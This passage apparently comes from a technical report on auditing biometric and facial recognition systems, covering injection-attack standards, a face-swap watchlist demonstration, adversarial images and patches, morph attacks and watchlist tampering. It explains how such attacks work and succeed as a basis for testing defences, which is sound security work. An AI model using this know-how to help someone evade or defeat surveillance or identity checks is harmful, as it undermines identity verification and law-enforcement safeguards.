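| Access to the product | Moderately difficult | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometrics | Photographs from the web | 0 | 0 |
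| Scrutiny | A trained operator watches remotely | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 19 | 17 |

The total is 36 points, so a product that this attack defeats fails at the Substantial level. But if the laboratory decides that the attack took experts in two unrelated fields, the two expertise scores rise from 5 and 4 to 7 and 6. The total becomes 40, the attack counts as High, and the same product passes at Substantial. The laboratory records the attack as a residual risk. A product can therefore be certified even though the laboratory has already defeated it. The supplier may keep the laboratory's report private, so a buyer has to ask for the list of residual risks.

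The laboratory must also run at least 300 genuine transactions. The rejection rate must match the one in the security target, and ISO/IEC recommends a maximum of 15%. That maximum is generous, since the DHS rally described earlier set its threshold at 5%. Three hundred transactions also give only a rough estimate. If four are rejected, the measured rate is 1.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

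### What the evaluation leaves out

CEN/TS 18099 excludes presentation attacks, so a full system also needs a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3. CEN/TS 18099 also excludes content that the system rejects for poor quality, but the newer working scope in the ISO/IEC draft drops this exclusion.

Neither text covers how well a supplier has implemented cryptographic components such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold keys. This is a large gap because, as ISO/IEC notes, defences against inserted images and video usually depend on cryptography. The draft requires cryptographic protection along the whole path from the camera to the biometric system, but a separate security evaluation has to establish whether the keys are safe.

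### The 2026 edition and the international standard

The "2026 edition" of the European specification is probably the 2024 text with a new year, since national bodies put their own year on a European document when they adopt it. Sweden's standards institute approved SIS-CEN/TS 18099:2026 in February 2026, but lists it as edition 1, with 37 pages and the same scope as before. Slovenia's 2025 version also has 37 pages and is marked on its cover as identical to the 2024 text. In May 2026, an Irish standards shop still listed the 2024 text as the latest edition. A revision may follow, since CEN approved the text for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European Standard.

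The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, began as a French proposal in October 2024. It combines biometric testing with information security testing, so ISO set up a joint working group from both fields. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, committee member Andrew Hughes, who works for the supplier FaceTec, says that biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to work, while information security testers ask "did I get in or not?"

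Hughes hoped for a stable draft by January 2026. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the document as a working draft whose comment period had closed. Publication was then due in 2027, and the latest date in the ISO/IEC proposal's project plan is 1 July 2027. But in February 2026, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026).

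Biometric Update reported that in July 2026 the experts were still discussing a minimum list of attack methods and thought the standard would probably weight attacks by complexity. There is no sign of an open dispute over either. A minimum list would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, because each laboratory now selects its own attacks. But it would also let suppliers prepare for the listed attacks, which is why NIST kept most of its attack types secret. A short public list plus some attacks chosen by the laboratory would be a reasonable compromise.

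An advantage of weighting is that old attacks can lose points as tools improve. The 2025 draft already has a points scale, so the open question is presumably how to set the values. If an attack falls from 41 points to 35 because its equipment has become cheap, a product that passed at Substantial with that attack as a residual risk would now fail. Certificates should therefore be dated, and buyers should ask for a new rating of residual risks as well as a test of new software versions.

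iBeta, a testing laboratory, didn't wait for the international text and began testing against the European specification in June 2026, up to Level 3, which corresponds to High. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, explains that iBeta judges the whole system, so a product gets credit if any of its security measures stops the attack. That suits a buyer who will use the entire product, but it doesn't show whether the dedicated injection detector works. iBeta's David Yambay recalled the limits as 39 points for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. The Level 2 limit matches the ISO/IEC draft, but the draft's High level excludes only attacks that the laboratory considers impractical and sets no other upper limit, so a buyer should check which rule iBeta applied.

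### What a pass can establish

Carta edited both standards and also directs CLR Labs, which sells evaluations. His slides put "ensure" in quotation marks when describing the method's purpose, and add that no system is invulnerable. Suppliers are less careful. In *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, iProov advertises that its product blocked every injection attempt across 40 days of independent testing. If so, the testers found no way in during that time, but the strength of this evidence depends on their skill, what they tried and how much help they had. A pass would be stronger evidence if the testing included more time, a second team or access to the source code.

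The upper bound for zero successes in the previous section doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the attacks the product will face, whereas these testers choose their attacks and stop when the time runs out. A rough model is more useful. Suppose a competent team has a 50% chance of finding a way in with 30 person-days of work. Half of all such evaluations would then end without a finding. If ten equally good teams each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

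1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because teams tend to try the same things first, and some products may have no weakness that a team of this kind can find. But attackers can also share what they discover, so a method that took an expert a month to create may take others an afternoon to repeat. Allgrove mentioned an online community of 45,000 users about delivering injection attacks.

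For the same reason, an advertised attack error rate of 0% isn't an estimate of how often attackers fail. The draft defines error rates only for genuine users, not for injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* nevertheless reports an attack error rate (APCER) of zero and an error rate for genuine users (BPCER) of 1.3% for the Innovatrics toolkit on Apple's iOS. The certificate is useful evidence about that toolkit, but it doesn't cover a version for Android, which Allgrove says is the target of most injection attacks.

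### Fixed surveillance cameras

CEN wrote its specification with remote identity checks in mind, where the customer owns the camera. A passer-by at a station does not control the camera, but the footage may cross a network before a server analyses it, and anyone with access to that network may be able to replace the footage. Secure sites such as border crossings resist masks better than most, but Biometric Update reports that their growing use of digital transmission could make them more vulnerable to injection.

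Parts of the method apply well to surveillance. The ISO/IEC draft covers the replacement of footage in transit and lists internet-connected devices with cameras as possible targets. Its working scope also refers to "recognition" where the European text had "verification", so it could cover watchlist searches. Some challenges would work too. For example, a server could change the camera's focus at random moments and check that the picture changes accordingly, although it couldn't make a crowd turn their heads.

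The ISO/IEC assumptions about the attacker fit watchlists less well, because they mostly describe an impostor who must match one particular victim. Someone trying to avoid a watchlist can use any face that isn't on it, or footage of an empty corridor.

The effort rating also understates the risk from insiders. Suppose an attack scores 40 points, 14 of them for critical information about the product and difficult access to it. An evaluation at the Substantial level would exclude that attack as too hard. But for a maintenance technician who already has the information and the access, the attack scores only 26 points, which is well within the level. An audit of a surveillance system should rate the attack again for each group of people with legitimate access.

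Genuine-user trials also need a different unit, because a bank counts transactions while a camera runs all day. If the software checked each stream once a minute and wrongly rejected 1% of the checks, every camera would produce about 14 false alarms a day. At the recommended ceiling of 15%, it would produce 216, and staff would soon ignore them.

In a better test, testers with a technician's access to a separate part of the network would replace live video with recorded footage while volunteers on a test watchlist walk past. Staff would record whether the system rejected the stream, how long it took anyone to notice and how many volunteers it missed in the meantime. Cameras that sign their video could make the replacement detectable, but experts cited by Biometric Update don't expect regulators to soon require proof of authenticity from the camera's own software.

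### The ESET demonstrations

Moore's best-known demonstration involved this kind of system. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's own news site, reports that he added himself to a facial recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face with the actor Tom Cruise's "in the camera feed". The system never flagged him, according to the report. Biometric Update identifies the station as Waterloo and the facial recognition software as Corsight's, and says Moore had approached security staff about a controlled test.

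Moore presented this at the RSAC conference in San Francisco in March 2026, but the idea was older. According to the programme for *Facing reality* (2025), a talk he gave at the National Cyber Security Show in Birmingham in April 2025, he would add himself to a watchlist and walk past undetected.

Moore altered the image after the camera captured it rather than wearing a disguise, so this was an injection attack. A wanted man would need access to the video to do the same. Neither account explains how the altered video reached the recognition software, or whether it replaced the station's own stream. WeLiveSecurity writes that anyone searching for Moore on the cameras would have seen the actor, but Biometric Update writes that the footage looked normal to human operators.

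If the matching software received a picture of Tom Cruise, it was correct not to report Jake Moore. The system failed because it accepted the altered picture as live video from its camera, and a more accurate matcher wouldn't fix that.

Neither account gives the number of walks, the threshold or the result of a walk without the face swap. Without that last result, we can't tell whether the swap caused the miss. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a Corsight product missed 11% of undisguised appearances at one setting. Even if the swap caused the miss, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. If Moore made several attempts and described only the one that worked, that success is even weaker evidence of the rate.

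In his other demonstration, Moore made a fictitious face and a doctored identity document, injected a video to pass a bank's liveness check and opened an account, which he then closed. According to WeLiveSecurity, he told the bank, which has since shut down that method. This is good evidence that the bank had a vulnerability, but in ISO/IEC's terms Moore had only discovered it, because neither report mentions a second success. The demonstration also doesn't show how often the attack would work at that bank, let alone at others.

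A proper repeat at the station would need perhaps 20 walks with the swap and 20 without. The testers would also need to record the threshold and describe in writing what access Moore had. If the system recognised him on nearly all the ordinary walks and on none of the 20 altered ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds at least 86% of the time for an attacker with the same access.

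## Testing inputs computed to mislead the matching model

An adversarial input is an image of a face with a change computed to move the matching software's similarity score. The change may be faint noise across a digital image or a pattern printed on a pair of glasses. Unlike a face swap, which replaces the person's face with someone else's, it leaves the person's own face in the picture, often still recognisable to an officer. Testers compute such changes themselves, within stated limits, and count how often the system's decision flips.

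### A change within a budget

Let x be the probe image, y the stored reference, s the similarity score and T the threshold. The tester looks for a change δ, no larger than a budget ε, that achieves one of two results:

- Impersonation, where x and y show different people: s(x + δ, y) ≥ T.
- Evasion, where x and y show the same person: s(x + δ, y) < T.

Without a budget, an attacker could simply swap in a photograph of the victim or black out the whole image. An evader who wants to trigger no watchlist alert must also score below T against everyone else on the list. Terms vary between authors. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call evasion "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a model already in use.

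For a digital image, the budget limits how much the pixel values may change, and it is hard to interpret unless the report names the measure of change. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) uses colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, each containing 37,632 values. If each value runs from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 under the L∞ measure means that no value may change by more than 8 levels, which is usually hard to see. The L2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the others change little. Changing every value by 8 levels has the same L2 size as turning about a dozen pixels from black to white.

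A street camera wouldn't record noise that faint on a distant face, so tests of printed or worn patterns instead limit the area a pattern covers and allow any colours inside it. Zhang and Sun allow glasses that cover up to 5% of the image in one test set, and patches that cover up to 10%. A real pattern also has to work after printing and as light, distance and angle change, so a success rate measured on altered files can't be assumed to apply on the street.

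Zhang and Sun define robustness as the share of inputs on which the system stays correct under every permitted change. If an attack using permitted changes succeeds on 30 of 100 faces, robustness to those changes is at most 70%, and a better attack may show it is lower.

### What the attacker can see

| Access | What the attacker learns | Who might have it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The model's parameters and internal values | Supplier's staff, anyone with a stolen copy | Computing time |
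| Scores only | The similarity score for each image he submits | Customer of a cloud service | Number of queries |
| Decisions only | Match or no match | User at a bank login | Even more queries |
| None | Nothing | Passer-by | Difference between the target and his own model |

An attacker with full access to the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score, while one who sees only the scores has to submit altered images and watch how the score changes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) calls full access largely unrealistic and notes that long series of queries are often infeasible. That is true of a passer-by, but less so of a former employee or anyone who recognises an open-source model inside a commercial product. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe attackers who need full access only once, to train a generator of adversarial images.

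More access cannot weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker can always ignore the extra access. If a laboratory reports 40% success when the attacker sees only match scores and 25% with full access to the model, its full-access attack was probably badly made, and the 25% figure does not show how well the system resists manipulation.

An attacker with no access can compute the change on a surrogate, a different model that he controls, and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of defences for face recognition, measures it as

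transfer score of model i = average over all other models j of (success rate against j ÷ success rate against i),

where the attacker computes every change on model i. A score of 1 means that he loses nothing by lacking access to the target. For one attack, *StyleAT* found the highest transfer score at the setting that also worked best with full access, so testers can't dismiss a strong full-access attack as too specialised to transfer. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) usually had more success with scores than with transfer alone, and reached up to 13.7% against Amazon's face comparison service at 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

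### A different face detector can hide a weakness

Transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to the matching model. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three published evasion attacks. They computed and tested the attacks with the same matching model, ArcFace, and varied only the steps before matching, using seven face detectors, which decide where to crop the image, and four methods of resizing it.

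The table shows how often LowKey, one of the three attacks, evaded the system.

| Detector used to compute the attack | Same detector in the system | RetinaFace | Dlib | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| MediaPipe | 100% | 54% | 99% | 22% |
| Centerface | 100% | 53% | 80% | 22% |

A tester with the right matching model but the wrong detector could report a 22% attack success rate for a system that a better-informed attacker defeats every time. Detectors crop the face differently, and a change computed for one crop may not work in another. In an analysis of attacks computed with Centerface, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much success the attacks lost with other detectors, so comparing crops is a poor way to predict that loss. The resizing method made almost no difference.

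The threshold in this study allowed 5% false matches, far more than is acceptable for a watchlist, so the 22% success rate would probably rise at the stricter settings police need. The published tables give no miss rate for unaltered photographs, so some of the successes may be ordinary misses.

The main experiment reused the crop from the original photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the altered image, as a real system would, the noise shifted the crop slightly. LowKey's average similarity score rose from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower means better evasion. The attack weakened even though it was computed using the same detector and matching model as the test.

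The MIM attack appeared to fail when it was computed with the simplest resizing method, leaving the average similarity at 0.87 against that method and 0.99 against the other three. When computed with any of the other methods, it pushed the average below zero. The matching model was the same throughout, so the failure presumably came from how the attack interacted with the resizing step. A laboratory that ran only the version computed with the simplest method would have called the system robust.

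Testers can catch such failures by first attacking a copy of the full pipeline, with the detector and resizing method the customer will use. If the attack fails against that copy even with full access and a generous budget, its failure under harder conditions is weak evidence that the system is robust.

### A ready-made set of test images

Computing new attacks for every system can take hours and usually requires full access to the system. Zhang and Sun's RobFace instead uses a fixed collection of altered faces, chosen because they transfer well between systems. It covers eight kinds of change: noise under two measures, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, ageing and pose. The tester runs the system once on each image and counts the correct decisions.

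Zhang and Sun selected the images using five recognition systems and then checked the results on others. Across all the systems, the correlation between scores from the collection and scores from a full-access attack ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other changes. Testing one system, FaceNet, with the collection took an average of 25 seconds per kind of change, compared with nearly three hours for the full-access attack.

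A high correlation shows that RobFace ranks systems well, but its scores can still be wrong. Its lighting scores differed visibly from the reference despite a correlation of 0.99. RobFace is therefore better for comparing versions of a product than for estimating how often an attack would succeed. One system was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses, so a buyer should ask for separate scores for each.

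Suppliers can also train their products on a public test. Zhang and Sun tried this with the system that had scored 0 against glasses. After training on the public images, it scored 0.98 on them and 0.52 on a new selection drawn with a different random seed, so about half of the gain carried over to new images. An auditor who uses this kind of test should keep the seed secret until the test is over.

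### Adapting the attack to the defence

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at a 2025 biometrics conference whose organisers also kept the final test secret. They gave teams images altered by ten attack methods, then tested the entries on four methods, three of which the teams hadn't seen. They generated the computed attacks with a surrogate model that was not among the systems under test.

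In one competition track, teams built detectors for altered images. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and rejected 3.5% of clean images. Another entry accepted every image, so it rejected no clean images but missed every attack.

In the other track, teams built matching systems that had to keep working under attack. The winning team blurred each image before matching it. Attacks on its system succeeded 31% of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the method:

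| Method | Evasion success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixel bits | 82% | Not tested |
| Grid of black lines | 71% | Not tested |
| Computed noise, first type (PI-FGSM) | 41% | 20% |
| Computed noise, second type (SI-FGSM) | 14% | 6% |

The two most successful methods required no computation against any model. Both leave visible marks that would exceed most noise budgets and that a human reviewer would probably notice, but the methods still matter for systems that run without a reviewer.

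Where Tremoço and colleagues tested evasion and impersonation with the same type of noise, evasion usually succeeded more often. The exception was the weakest entry, which had an error rate of 39% on clean images, compared with 50% for guessing. The higher success rate of evasion is a problem for watchlists, because a listed person only needs to avoid being matched.

Blurring did well against noise that the organisers had computed before they saw any entries. An attacker who learns that a bank blurs its images will look for a change that survives blurring, and LowKey already allows for some blur. A fair test of a defence is therefore adaptive, meaning that testers know how the defence works, can run it themselves and have time to revise an attack that fails. When Croft and colleagues revised LowKey to allow for several detectors and resizing methods, its success against a system with OpenCV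 rose from 66% to 90%.

Attackers share methods, as they do for injection, so a defence may not stay secret for long. Suppliers may still object that adaptive tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and this objection is reasonable if the aim is to predict how many attacks will succeed next month. An audit can report success rates for attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. *StyleAT* also includes attackers with partial knowledge.

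### What a mathematical proof covers

When even an adaptive attack fails, a better one may still exist. Certified robustness rules that out for a defined set of changes. The simplest version starts from a proven limit on the model's sensitivity, called a Lipschitz constant, K:

|s(x + δ, y) − s(x, y)| ≤ K × ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. If the original score is a distance m from the threshold, no change smaller than m/K can flip the decision. With m = 0.2 and K = 0.1, every change smaller than 2 is harmless, including changes that nobody has thought of.

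Successful attacks set an upper limit on robustness, and a proof sets a lower one. If testers who may alter each image only up to a fixed limit defeat the system on 30 of 100 faces, and a proof shows that no alteration within that limit can defeat it on 40 others, the system is robust on between 40% and 70% of the faces.

Calculating K exactly is impractical for large networks. Designers can instead build a network with a known limit or use randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these two approaches as the current leaders for L2 changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, shows that smoothing also works by limiting sensitivity. For a system with two answers, match and no match, its formula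 reduces to

R = σ × Ψ⁻¹(p),

where R is the largest L2 change the guarantee covers, σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the more common answer and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies give a match. R is then about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 37,632 values, alters each one by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, while the L∞ budget in the earlier example was 8 levels. Glasses that cover 5% of the image and turn that area from black to white make a change with an L2 size of about 43, which is far larger than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

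Zhang and Sun note that the theory doesn't extend to changes in brightness, position or scale. If the proof starts from the cropped face, it doesn't cover the face detector either. Croft and colleagues found that noise can shift the crop. Even a small shift may be a large change by the L2 measure. A proof for small changes also doesn't rule out a larger hidden trigger that someone planted in the model.

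According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing can certify an image wrongly, typically in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and even that rate makes it unsuitable for critical security uses. For an audit the error seems tolerable, since the choice of budget matters far more. The amount of computation is a bigger problem, because each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. At 10,000 runs per image, checking 30,000 passers-by a day would take 300 million runs. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, so an operator who turns smoothing off to save money loses it.

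### Commercial services and commissioned work

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) described their study as the first adversarial audit of commercial facial recognition systems. They used ordinary image-editor filters rather than computed changes. They tested how well services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ classified gender, age and smiles, but did not test identification.

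After the researchers added colour noise to 1,600 small celebrity portraits, Amazon's service found a face in 20 of them, compared with 318 for Face++ and 683 for Microsoft. On 7,000 larger photographs with the same noise setting, Amazon's service found 6,229 faces, while the other two found fewer than 2,500 each. A ranking of robustness from one set of photographs may therefore not hold for another.

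Noise also affected demographic groups unequally. On the original celebrity portraits, Microsoft's accuracy in classifying gender differed by 1 percentage point between the best and worst groups. Colour noise widened the gap to 36 points, and Black men and women had the lowest accuracy. These figures are too old to describe today's services, but auditors should report attack results by group.

Commissioned tests may be more thorough, but the public often sees only a description. Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, a case study on the British government's website, says the company attacked a verification system with manipulated images and looked for features that influenced it too much. Advai found biases related to beards, glasses and sex, and gave non-technical readers a comparative rating. It acknowledges that its attacks may not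 cover every real situation. The case study doesn't name the client or give a budget, access level or success rate, so outsiders can't judge how hard the system was to defeat.

### People, vehicles and number plates

Video surveillance also uses person detectors, models that find people in a picture before anyone tries to identify them. Since these models don't compare a face with a reference, an evader instead tries to push the detector's confidence that a person is present below its threshold, for instance with a pattern on his clothes.

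*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against such patterns in the physical world. The researchers photographed 30 patterns at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90° to 90° and under five levels of light. The defences did worst when the pattern was within 30° of facing the camera, where detection accuracy was 30–50% lower than at other angles. One defence that did well on digital images did worse than many others on photographs, because it tended to mistake people for patterns.

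An average over all angles would understate the risk from someone who walks straight towards the camera. The sample was also small, at 540 frames. Photographing every pattern separately at each distance and light level takes 450 frames for a single angle, so most combinations must have gone untested. *AdvScene* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field, where most studies report an attack's performance from a few viewpoints or distances rather than across a whole scene.

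Testers can't safely estimate results at untested distances or angles by assuming that an attack weakens smoothly as either increases. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested cut-out figures at different distances and angles and found erratic results, which it attributes partly to ambient light and losses in the imaging process. Some patterns still worked at extreme angles.

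Results for vehicles vary in the same way. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patterns on three cars filmed from the air. Lower scores on its scale mean a stronger attack. One pattern scored 0.20 to 0.34 on a side street but 0.21 to 0.75 in a car park. The pattern that worked best in digital tests did not work best on film.

An attack's success rate per frame can exaggerate the danger, because a camera gets many chances to see the same person. If a pattern hides someone in 80% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of staying hidden for one second at 25 frames per second is 0.8^25, or about 0.4%. Real frames are not independent, and neither are repeated trials with one mask, so testers should measure success over complete walks past the camera, using the operator's own rule for how many detections trigger an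 alert.

Re-identification software follows a person from one camera to the next by comparing clothing and body shape. The original formula applies, but if the person wears a pattern computed to mislead the model past both cameras, it appears in both the probe and the reference, and the two altered images may still match. Testers should try the pattern at both cameras and at only one, as when someone puts on a jacket between them.

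A number-plate reader produces text, so the tester compares the characters it reads with those on the plate. If the police search for an exact match, a driver can evade the system by causing one wrong character, but to impersonate a particular car, every character read must match that car's plate. A system that also accepts near matches is harder to evade but will lead police to stop more innocent drivers, so the test report should state which matching rule was used.

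## Testing enrolled images, training data and the delivered model

Some manipulation happens before the camera records anyone. An applicant can submit a passport photograph that also matches an accomplice, an insider can change the watchlist, and someone involved in training the model can build a hidden rule into it. Tests at the camera can miss all of this because the system still works normally for almost everyone.

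### One photograph for two people

A face morph is a single image blended from photographs of two or more people. If a passport office prints a morph of two people on a passport, both can travel on a genuine document. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) notes that applicants in most European countries bring their own printed photograph, which lets them submit a morph. Face recognition software has to tolerate differences between two photographs of the same person, and a good morph stays within that tolerance for both contributors.

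Human checks don't reliably catch morphs either. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* (2026) covers a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented at a workshop. Untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as matches for the fraudster, and telling them about morphs improved their performance by only 10%.

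To measure how dangerous a morph is, testers compare it with fresh images of each contributor. The basic measure is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that a system accepts for both people. With several images per person, the result depends on the counting rule. Suppose a system accepts a morph for Anna on 8 of 10 images and for Berta on 5 of 10:

- The "MinMax" version of MMPMR counts a success, because each woman got through at least once.
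- The fully mated version (FMMPMR) counts a failure, because it requires all ten images of both women to match.
- The "ProdAvg" version multiplies the two shares and gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A test report should therefore name the rule and say how many attempts a real gate would allow. Ferrara and colleagues avoid choosing a single rule by reporting a table, the morphing attack potential (MAP), which ISO/IEC 20059:2025 now describes:

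MAP[r, c] = share of morphs for which at least c systems accept at least r images of each person.

One study tested 5,748 morphs on four openly available recognition models, with ten images per person from a simulated border gate. Each model's threshold was set to allow 0.1% false matches.

| Images accepted for each person | At least 1 system | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
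| At least 1 of 10 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Morphs that count towards the right-hand columns are useful to attackers who don't know which software border control uses. Those that count towards the lower rows work consistently rather than by luck.

These low figures are less reassuring than they look, because a model that rejects many genuine comparisons will also reject many morphs. Three of the four models wrongly rejected 27% to 31% of genuine comparisons, and the best rejected 6%, while European border guidance requires less than 5%. The figures also depend on the mix of morphs tested, since evenly blended morphs succeeded about twice as often as uneven ones.

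The formula is also flawed because it counts accepting systems separately for each person. If one system accepts a morph only for Anna and another accepts it only for Berta, the morph counts in the first column, even though no single system accepts it for both women. An auditor should ask for a count that requires the same system to accept the morph for both.

Matchers have become more accurate but remain vulnerable to morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation, compares each matcher's mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) with its ordinary miss rate. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026), NIST's Mei Ngan showed that the miss rates of leading developers' matchers had fallen markedly over seven years, while the matchers' vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

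### Detecting morphs with and without a trusted photograph

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, usually for traces left by the morphing software. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as one taken live at the border. NIST reports two error rates for both kinds. MACER is the share of morphs that the detector mistakes for ordinary photographs, and BSCER is the share of ordinary photographs that it mistakes for morphs. These are the counterparts of APCER and BPCER for image files.

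In a press release of August 2025, NIST summarised the best results:

| Detector | Morphing software | Morphs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Familiar from training | Up to 100%, at 1% false detections |
| Single-image | Unfamiliar | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | Open-source and closed-source | 72% to 90% |

The release states the false detection rate only for the 100% figure. For differential detection, Biometric Update reports Ngan's example of a leading algorithm that detects about 72% of morphs at a 1% false positive rate.

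Single-image detection has improved since Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, that algorithms generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. When the researchers printed and scanned photographs from that set, most algorithms classified nearly all of them as morphs, including the genuine ones.

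The result for morphs made with unfamiliar software matters most for security. As with attack species, auditors should keep at least one morphing tool secret from the supplier and report the results for each tool separately. If the passport office accepts photographs by post, auditors should also print and scan both the morphs and the genuine photographs.

As with watchlist alerts, most flags will be false if morphs are rare. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass a border's gates each day and two carry morphed passports. A differential detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos would flag about 100 honest travellers a day and one or two with morphed passports, so about one flag in 70 would be correct. The real proportion of morphs is unknown. Ngan suggests running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which would also help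 agencies estimate that proportion.

### What an office does with a flagged photograph

In NIST's guidance on operational use, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (NIST IR 8584), Ngan and Grother (2025) advise agencies to set the detector's threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of flags staff can investigate.

At a border, an officer can take a new, high-quality photograph of a flagged traveller. Call the passport photograph M, the original live photograph X and the new one Y. For an honest traveller the similarity scores should follow the order

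s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y),

because X and Y show the same face on the same day and Y is the better picture. If s(M, Y) is far below the usual score for two photographs of one person and the passport is recent, M may be a morph. Ageing, injury or surgery can also lower the score, so the officer needs other evidence, such as a mole that appears in only one picture or a fingerprint stored on the passport.

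When someone applies for a passport by post, the passport office has no live photograph of them, but it may hold earlier ones. Staff can compare the new photograph with these and also search the whole database with it. A genuine photograph should return the applicant's own photographs with very high scores, while a morph should return one or both contributors with high but reduced scores. NIST tested this method in 2022 and detected 65% of morphs at a false detection rate of 0.1%, and 77% at 1%, when only the applicant was in the database.

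Adding a morph detector can weaken a system's face matching. Ngan and Grother describe a gate where morph detection increases the number of honest travellers who are turned away, and the operator compensates by making the face matcher less strict. That lets more ordinary impostors through, so auditors should repeat the matching tests after anyone installs a morph detector.

Ngan and Grother consider it more effective to keep morphs out, ideally by having trained staff take the photograph in person. A photo booth that sends pictures directly to the agency is less trustworthy, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph to the camera. To test the whole office, auditors could, with its management's approval, submit fictitious applications containing morphs and count how many lead to a passport.

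### Insertions, replacements and deletions

Watchlists have a different weakness, because people on them don't usually supply their own photographs. The main risk is someone with access to the database, who can change it in three ways:

- An inserted record causes alerts for a person the police had no authority to look for.
- A replaced image lets the wanted person pass and may cause alerts for a stranger under his name.
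- A deleted record lets the wanted person pass, and nothing in the day's alerts shows that anything is missing.

Checking the list on screen can miss tampering, because staff see names and photographs but the software searches templates. If someone deletes or swaps only the template, the record still looks correct.

A better check starts from the case files that authorise each entry, which the watchlist's administrators should not be able to edit. The auditor searches the watchlist with every authorised photograph and checks that each search returns the right record. This should reveal missing records, wrong faces and swapped templates. The photographs must not come from the watchlist itself, because if an insider has replaced both an image and its template, the two will still match.

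To find inserted records, the auditor lists every template in the search index and looks for a current authorisation for each. Comparing totals would miss an insider who deleted one record and added another. Comparing the templates with one another can also reveal a face that appears under two names.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a less obvious kind of insertion, in which an attacker enrols a specially prepared face that others can later match by presenting a trigger. The paper explains that, unlike a morph, such a record isn't tied to particular attackers. An authorisation check would miss it if the attacker enrolled through the normal procedure, so systems that accept applicants' own photographs should also inspect the images.

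These checks show only the state of the list at the time the auditor runs them. An insider could delete a record before a deployment and restore it that evening. The police should therefore repeat the checks at the start and end of each deployment, and independent logs should record any database changes in between.

### Planted control records

Auditors can also add control records whose correct results they know in advance. They put consenting volunteers on the watchlist under test identities that look like ordinary entries to the administrators, and keep other volunteers off it. A search for a listed volunteer should return that person's test identity, and a search for an unlisted one should return no match.

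Still images make the most precise controls. If the auditor submits the same file to the same software and database, the similarity score should stay the same, apart from small variations that the auditor can measure beforehand. If a control score falls from 71 to 66 overnight, someone has probably changed the model, the template or the image processing. Alerts alone might not reveal the change, since both scores could be above the threshold.

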